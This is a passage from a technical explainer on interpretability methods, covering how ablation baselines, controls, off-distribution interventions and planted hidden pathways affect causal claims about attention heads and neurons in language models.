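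Holding the backups fixed would also be a good way to compare baselines. If zero and mean ablation still ranked the main heads differently, the backups couldn't be the cause. The researchers did something similar for normalisation by holding its scaling factors at their normal values. This raised the score for finding backups from 0.941 to 0.983, so rescaling had been adding noise to the ranking.

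A coding error can have an even larger effect. Each attention head produces a list of numbers, and the model then mixes these lists to form the layer's output. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) examines the natural mistake of zeroing a slice of the output after this mixing. Suppose two heads produce 3 and 5, and the layer outputs their sum and difference, 8 and −2. Removing the first head should give 5 and −5. Zeroing the first output instead gives 0 and −2, which removes only part of each head's contribution.

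On a task of copying repeated sequences, the effects measured in this mistaken way had a correlation of 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. If a researcher compared mistaken zero ablations with correct mean ablations, the disagreement would look like an extreme effect of the choice of baseline.

The performance measure can instead hide a difference between baselines. The intact model in that study was right 99.5% of the time. Suppose the right answer normally leads by 6 points, and the lead falls to 1 under zero ablation and to 5 under mean ablation. Accuracy doesn't change, so the two baselines look equivalent. They can also look equivalent when both reduce a model to guessing. The lead, or the probability of the right answer, would show the difference.

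Controls are necessary because a harsher baseline makes almost any ablation look important. In the grammar study, setting the selected units to the mean reduced performance by 7.88% on average, but doing the same to random units reduced it by 5.82%. Only about two percentage points of the drop were specific to the selected units. Researchers comparing baselines should therefore check whether each one separates the selected components from the controls, as well as whether the damage is similar.

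The controls should resemble the selected components as closely as possible. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses controls with the same number and type of components as the selected set. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* chose its top five heads on one set of examples and tested them on another, comparing them with 1,000 random sets of heads and 1,000 sets from the same layers. Ablating the selected heads did substantially more damage than ablating either kind of control, and the ranking of all 144 heads was nearly the same on both sets of examples (rank correlation 0.974). A correctly coded ablation can therefore give a repeatable ranking, but repeating it with the same baseline can't reveal an error caused by that baseline.

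*Conditional Co-Ablation* uses an even stricter control. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, the researchers chose the 16 that best matched the main name heads in depth, damage to the task and total change to the model's output. Removing these sets instead of the main heads reduced the score for finding backups from about 0.94 to 0.40, so the score depended on which heads were missing, not only on how much the ablation disturbed the model.

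A researcher commenting on the blog post *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* warns that replacing many components with zeros or means can produce almost any desired result, because a search can choose components whose ablation effects cancel. For example, if one component always adds 6 to a score and another always subtracts 6, zeroing both leaves the score unchanged. The search might then exclude both from the circuit, even though zeroing either one alone would change the score by 6. The researcher suggests random ablations instead, which would make it harder for a search to rely on one exact cancellation.

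### Does the question determine the baseline?

One explanation for these disagreements is that the baselines measure different things, so their rankings need not match. Miller and colleagues write that "the ablation determines the task". For the name task, they recommend zero ablation if the researcher wants the circuit to include the mechanism for recognising that the next word should be a name, and mean ablation if the researcher takes that context for granted and only wants to know how the model chooses between the names.

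In Guo and colleagues' experiments, a component's measured effect depended on which prompt supplied the replacement activation. When they replaced the first feed-forward layer's activation with one from a prompt about a different subject and a different relation, such as citizenship instead of ownership, the effect was 0.214. It fell to 0.081 when the two prompts shared the relation, but only to 0.172 when they shared the subject. The tenth attention layer showed the opposite pattern, with its effect falling from 0.067 to 0.014 when the prompts shared the subject. So the first layer mainly carries information about the relation and the attention layer mainly carries information about the subject, a difference that a single ranking of their importance would not show.

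A reader of Miller and colleagues' blog post argued that every sufficiently clear question has a correct ablation, and pointed out that "mean ablation" is incomplete unless the dataset is specified. An average over ordinary web text, rather than over name prompts, should also remove the signal that a name comes next, and so should work as well as zero ablation. The researchers agreed.

For an always-active component, however, the average over web text can be very different from zero. Replacing the component's activation with that average removes the signal about names but keeps any offset the component has on all text, while replacing it with zero removes both. A circuit that performs the task with zeros everywhere else must therefore supply every offset the model needs, including those unrelated to names. This requirement is reasonable if the question is how to reproduce the behaviour from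 scratch, but not if it is how the model recognises that a name should come next.

Even when the question an ablation should answer is clear, some choices of method remain open. Miller and colleagues see no general reason to prefer either the mean or resampling, though the choice can change a result dramatically. They list six decisions in testing a circuit, including which tokens to ablate and whether to ablate heads or connections. Each of the seven earlier studies they reviewed used a different combination of choices.

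Even the order of averaging affects how much of the right name's lead a circuit appears to preserve. Suppose the right name leads by 1 on one prompt and by 3 on another in the full model, and by 1 and 1.5 in the circuit. Dividing the circuit's average lead by the model's gives 62.5%, while averaging the percentages for each prompt gives 75%, and both are reasonable summaries.

Méloux and colleagues recommend varying the intervention and reporting how the circuit changes. Guo and colleagues varied one arbitrary setting, the number of similar prompts from which they drew each replacement. They tried values from 1 to 100, as well as prompts chosen at random. The effect of the first feed-forward layer ranged from 0.124 to 0.189 but was always at least 2.5 times that of the tenth attention layer.

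## When an effect comes from an unnatural state

Trying several baselines can show that a result depends on the inserted value, but not why. One possible reason is that the replacement puts the network in a state that no normal input produces. Later layers may then respond through pathways they don't normally use, changing the output for a reason that has little to do with the component's usual role. Li and Janson's term "spoofing" covers this case, among others.

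### Why a swap can create a new state

*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this happens. Suppose the natural activations of two neurons fill a disc of radius r. Measured from the centre, one input produces the point (r, 0) and another produces (0, r), both on the edge. Taking the first neuron's value from the first input and the second neuron's value from the second gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre, about 41% further out than the furthest natural state.

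They prove that a region is safe from this only if it contains every combination of the values its coordinates take separately. Among convex regions (those without gaps or dents), only boxes with sides parallel to the axes qualify. Most kinds of dependence between neurons break this condition, and the earlier pair of units that always agree is an extreme case.

In the same picture, replacing the first neuron's value with its value at the disc's centre never moves a state out of the disc. Replacing it with zero is safe only if the disc lies near zero on that neuron's axis. If the disc has a radius of 1 and its centre is at (100, 100), zeroing one neuron puts the state at least 100 radii from the centre.

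Grant and colleagues also measured three common kinds of edit in Llama-based language models: adding the difference between two averages, replacing hidden states with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and swapping learned directions. All three moved hidden states further from the natural distribution than natural samples were from each other. They stress that this alone doesn't make the conclusions of such experiments wrong.

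### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Divergence from natural activations is harmless to many claims if it doesn't affect later layers. Suppose the next layer uses only the sum of two activations. Raising one by 5 and lowering the other by 5 may create a combination that never occurs naturally, but their sum doesn't change, so the next layer's output stays the same.

Pernicious divergence activates a hidden pathway, which is a unit or direction that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after the edit. Grant and colleagues give the example of a small network that answers "A" if any of three ReLU units fires, and "B" otherwise. The third unit computes

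ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

Class A inputs produce the hidden states (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B inputs produce (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The third unit never fires because its sum is 0 for both A states and negative for both B states.

A researcher now tries to turn B into A by adding the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first B state becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The third unit's sum rises to 0.5, so it fires while the other two stay inactive. The network outputs "A", as the researcher predicted, but only because of a unit that no natural A input activates. The second B state becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) and also produces "A", but through a unit that class A inputs do use, so the two cases can't be distinguished by their outputs alone.

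Projecting the first edited state onto the line between the two natural A states gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), and the answer returns to "B". Grant and colleagues take this to confirm that the divergence caused the change. But the projected state is the average of the two A states, and no A input produces it. The second edited state projects to the same point, so the projection also undoes the change that ran through a normal unit. An average of several states can therefore fail to produce an answer that each of those states produces.

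An edit can also look harmless in one context and change the answer in another. In an extended version of the example, a third class, C, normally wins only when a separate context signal exceeds 1. After the edit, it wins once the signal exceeds 0.75. A researcher who tested only signals below 0.75 would miss this change. Checking every context is infeasible, so Grant and colleagues recommend testing an edit in several.

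### A penalty for leaving the natural states

Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for a direction that carries a particular variable. It adjusts the direction by gradient descent until swapping activations along it between two inputs changes the answer as predicted. Grant and colleagues added a penalty to this search. For each swap, they average natural states that have the variable values the edited state should have, and penalise the edited state's distance from that average.

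In a 7-billion-parameter model, small penalties reduced divergence without lowering accuracy. In an artificial ten-class task, training with only a version of the penalty cut a measure of divergence from 0.032 to 0.007. The resulting directions also worked better on classes left out of training.

The penalty requires natural examples labelled with the right variable values. It discourages harmless and pernicious divergence alike, and Grant and colleagues say that a hidden pathway may remain even when the divergence is smaller. They tested the modified version only on artificial tasks. The penalty is also designed for finding a direction, so researchers can't use it to choose which constant to insert when ablating a neuron.

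### Waking a dormant direction

An earlier paper had shown that a swap can succeed by combining two directions that do nothing separately. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, use a network with input x, three hidden units and an output:

hidden units = (x, 0, x)

output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The first unit is "disconnected", because it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is "dormant", because it could affect the output but is always 0. The third varies with the input and affects the output.

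Suppose x is 1, and a researcher swaps in the activation from an input of 5 along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. Swapping only the third unit would have the same effect, even though this swap leaves the third unit unchanged. The output changes because the first unit differs between the two inputs, and swapping along the combined direction transfers part of that difference to the second unit, which affects the output.

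Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2-small on the task of choosing the right name. Swapping one direction in a feed-forward layer reduced the right name's lead by 46.7%. When they kept only the part of the direction that the layer's output weights can read, the lead fell by 13.5%. Swapping the layer's whole activation increased the lead by 8%. By contrast, a direction in the hidden state reduced the lead by 140.7% and 127.5% in the first two tests, so its effect hardly depended on an unread part. They also found an effective direction after giving the feed-forward layer random weights, which suggests that the effect doesn't come from anything the layer had learned.

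Makelov and colleagues define a dormant direction as one where swapping in natural values barely changes the output but some other value changes it a lot. The later conference version, by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), describes these other values as "out of distribution". A component that is always active, with a value between 100 and 102, can also fit this definition. If later layers depend on its overall level but not on its small variations, swapping in natural values has almost no effect, while setting it to zero breaks the network. The massive activations in LLaMA2-7B behave this way.

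### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call such results an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They point out that the third unit in the three-unit network, which everyone accepts as genuine, also fails the test of keeping only the readable part of a direction. Swapping that unit from 1 to 5 gives an output of 5, but swapping only the readable part of its direction gives 1.8.

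Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. They reproduced the result that swapping the feed-forward direction changes about 4% of the model's answers, and read this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a large shift in the lead matters even if few answers change, because several components usually contribute to an answer. In a second experiment, on recalling facts, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction might not work for any other pair.

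The three-unit example does show that the readable-part test isn't conclusive by itself. But Makelov and colleagues also used other evidence, and the results from the whole-layer swap and the random weights still need explaining. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version, which keeps the word "illusion".

The example also shows why leaving the natural states is a poor criterion for judging an intervention. Changing the third unit from 1 to 5 gives (1, 0, 5), which is unnatural because the first and third units are normally equal. The mismatch is harmless here because the output ignores the first unit, but in a real network nobody knows in advance which units later layers will ignore.

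### Pathways planted on purpose

Liu and Chen made the question testable by adding hidden pathways to four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters (GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B). Each added unit fires only if the input to a later layer goes further in some direction than it does on any test prompt. On those prompts, the units output exactly zero and the models' decisions stay the same.

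The tasks were to choose "is" or "are" to match a noun and "he" or "she" to match a person. An edit succeeded if it changed the answer to the one for another prompt. The researchers then switched the planted pathways off and repeated the edit. If the answer changed back, the edit had worked through a planted pathway.

They ran 1,405,500 edits and first tested whether distance from natural activations could identify these false successes. Their measures included the distance to the nearest natural activation and the distance from a flat surface fitted to the 30 nearest ones (local PCA). They scored each measure by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random false success above a random genuine one (0.5 is guessing).

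Neither measure scored above 0.62. On the pronoun task, both scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so false successes tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. This is probably because a planted pathway lets a small edit change the decision, while genuine successes often need a larger edit.

A third measure, Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for how much the activations normally vary in each direction, scored from 0.28 to 0.82. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, flags an inserted activation if this distance exceeds 2. It labels the divergence pernicious if the edit's effect is also at least a tenth of the original difference in output. An important component with a genuine effect could easily meet both conditions. The distance threshold is also strict for components with many entries, because the average squared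 Mahalanobis distance of natural activations equals the number of entries. A typical distance for an attention head with 64 entries is therefore about 8.

### Clamping the later layers

Liu and Chen had more success with a test of what happens after the edit. It has four steps:

1. Run the model on natural prompts and group the runs by answer. For each later feed-forward neuron, record the range that contains the middle 99.8% of its activations in each group.
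2. Make the edit and note the model's answer.
3. Make the same edit again, but move any later neuron that leaves its natural range for that answer back to the nearest limit. Do this layer by layer, so that each layer receives the corrected values.
4. Subtract the answer's new lead from its lead in step 2, and divide by the median lead on natural prompts.

For example, suppose the median natural lead is 4. If the edited answer leads by 5 without clamping and trails by 1 with it, clamping has lowered the lead by 6, so the score is 6/4 = 1.5. Unusual activity in later neurons then accounts for more than a typical lead. If clamping changes nothing, the score is 0.

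The researchers planted four kinds of pathway. The first used new units that are normally silent. The others added to the activations of one, 64 or 128 existing neurons. With 128, they kept every neuron within its natural range, so only the combination was unnatural. They also tried a strict clamp and a projection. The clamp acts only on neurons that are active in fewer than 1% of natural runs with the same answer. The projection first moves each later layer's activations onto a flat surface fitted to 30 similar natural ones. The table gives the range of AUROC scores across models and tasks.

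| Planted pathway | Distance at the edit | Strict clamp | Range clamp | Projection, then range clamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New silent units | 0.21–0.61 | 0.82–1.00 | 0.83–1.00 | 0.82–0.99 |
| One existing neuron | 0.25–0.60 | 0.54–0.77 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.85–0.95 |
| 64 existing neurons | 0.23–0.62 | 0.51–0.73 | 0.82–0.96 | 0.82–0.94 |
| 128 neurons, all kept in range | 0.20–0.54 | 0.48–0.58 | 0.39–0.94 | 0.48–0.90 |

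The range clamp scores 0.82–1.00 when single neurons leave their natural ranges. Silent units score high partly because clamping them to zero is almost the same as switching the pathway off.

When every neuron stays in range, the range clamp scores only 0.39–0.70 on the three larger models. Projection raises this to 0.73–0.85 on both Pythia models and on Qwen's verb task, but scores close to chance on the pronoun task in Qwen and GPT-2. No existing method reliably detects this kind of pathway.

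Optimised edits were especially likely to use the planted pathways. On the pronoun task, 81–100% of DAS's successes came through these pathways when individual neurons left their natural ranges. Optimal ablation's fitted constants might also work through a hidden pathway, but Liu and Chen didn't test them.

### Unmodified models

Liu and Chen then applied the range clamp to models without planted pathways. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful standard edits scored above 1. They also ran a version of DAS that couldn't use either the direction ordinary DAS had found or the direction in which hidden states vary most. None of its 2,232 successes in Pythia-6.9B scored above 1.

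Standard edits in Qwen2.5-7B produced no such cases either, but restricted DAS did. Its successes scored above 1 in 49 of 154 cases on the verb task and 10 of 71 on the pronoun task. All these cases above 1 came from edits at the last token. None appeared under the strict clamp, so they involve normally active neurons pushed outside their usual ranges. Liu and Chen call them candidates because no one knows the true mechanism in an unmodified model and later layers can compensate for the clamping.

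The low rates elsewhere are reassuring only about pathways that push individual neurons out of range. In the models with planted pathways, a score above 1 caught 80–94% of false successes in which at least one neuron went out of range, but at most 2.6% of those in which every neuron stayed in range.

### Applying the test to always-active components

None of these edits set a component to zero or to its mean, so their implications for ablation are inferred. Suppose an ablation pushes a later neuron that normally lies between 100 and 102 down to 60. The strict clamp would leave it at 60, because the neuron is active in every natural run, while the range clamp would move it back to 100. A researcher studying always-active components therefore needs the range clamp, or a projection if the combination of values may be unnatural.

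Even the range clamp can miss damage from a lost offset. In the earlier A + B example, zeroing A reduces the sum to 0 or 2, so the unit with a threshold of 11 never fires. The clamp would raise the sum to 10, the lowest natural value, but the unit would still not fire. The output would therefore stay the same, even though the sum was far outside its natural range. The test is designed to detect unusual activity that drives an answer, so it misses this case, where the unit fails to fire because activity it needs is missing.

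The test would also need changes to handle massive activations. It clamps only feed-forward neurons at the last token, while many massive activations occur at the first token and affect the rest of the text through attention. It also compares each edited run with natural runs that gave the same answer, and there may be none if zeroing makes the model produce nonsense.

### Checks for an ordinary ablation

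A simple precaution is to plot the component's natural activations at the same token positions as the ablation and mark the replacement value. If the activations average 10 with a standard deviation of 2, zero is five standard deviations away. The plot would also show whether the mean falls in a gap between two clusters. But Liu and Chen's results mean that the plot can't prove an effect is natural or false, however typical or unusual the replacement value looks.

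The same kind of plot is useful later in the network. Makelov and colleagues plotted the feed-forward layer's output along the direction that guides the name heads. Before the swap, the output differed only slightly between prompts with the names in different orders. After the swap, the difference was large and had the opposite sign, which showed that the swap had activated something that is normally almost dormant. In networks with ReLUs, a researcher can also list the units that fire only during the ablation.

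Another check is to move the activation gradually to its replacement. For zero ablation, the inserted value is (1 − t)·a(x), with t rising from 0 to 1. Suppose the component normally lies between 8 and 12, and a later unit fires only if it falls below 3. Starting from 10, the activation leaves its natural range when t passes 0.2, but the output jumps only when t passes 0.7. The whole effect comes from values outside that range. If the output had changed before t reached 0.2, at least part of the effect would occur within the natural range.

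In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026), Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues ran a similar sweep on six attention heads in GPT-2-small, moving each from its activation on one prompt to its activation on another. They measured the interaction, or how much a head's effect depends on the state of the rest of the network. For example, suppose the output is the product of a component M and the rest of the network, R. Moving M from 3 to 1 lowers the output by 8 when R is 4, but only by 4 when R is 2, so the interaction is 4.

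They prove that the interaction can't exceed the distance M moves times the distance R moves times the greatest curvature of the later layers' response. In the sweep, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance. Zeroing a component that lies between 100 and 102 moves it by at least 100, while resampling moves it by at most 2, so zeroing allows a much larger interaction. If the later layers respond linearly, there is no interaction at any distance.

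A smooth sweep doesn't rule out an offset effect, though. In a linear network, the output changes linearly as the activation goes to zero, even if most of the change comes from losing the offset. Comparing zero ablation with mean ablation is a better way to detect offsets than a sweep, which is more useful for finding thresholds.

Shifting a control component by the same amount also helps. The researcher should match the size of the change that reaches the next layer, because components have different outgoing weights. If shifting the control does as much damage, the network may be sensitive to any disturbance that large. Tuomi used random directions in Phi-2 as this kind of control.

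The component can also serve as its own control. If its average activation is 10, raising each activation by 10 moves it as far from its usual level as lowering it by 10. If only the downward shift damages the output, the size of the shift can't fully explain the damage, and the researcher can use the sweep to find where the damage begins.
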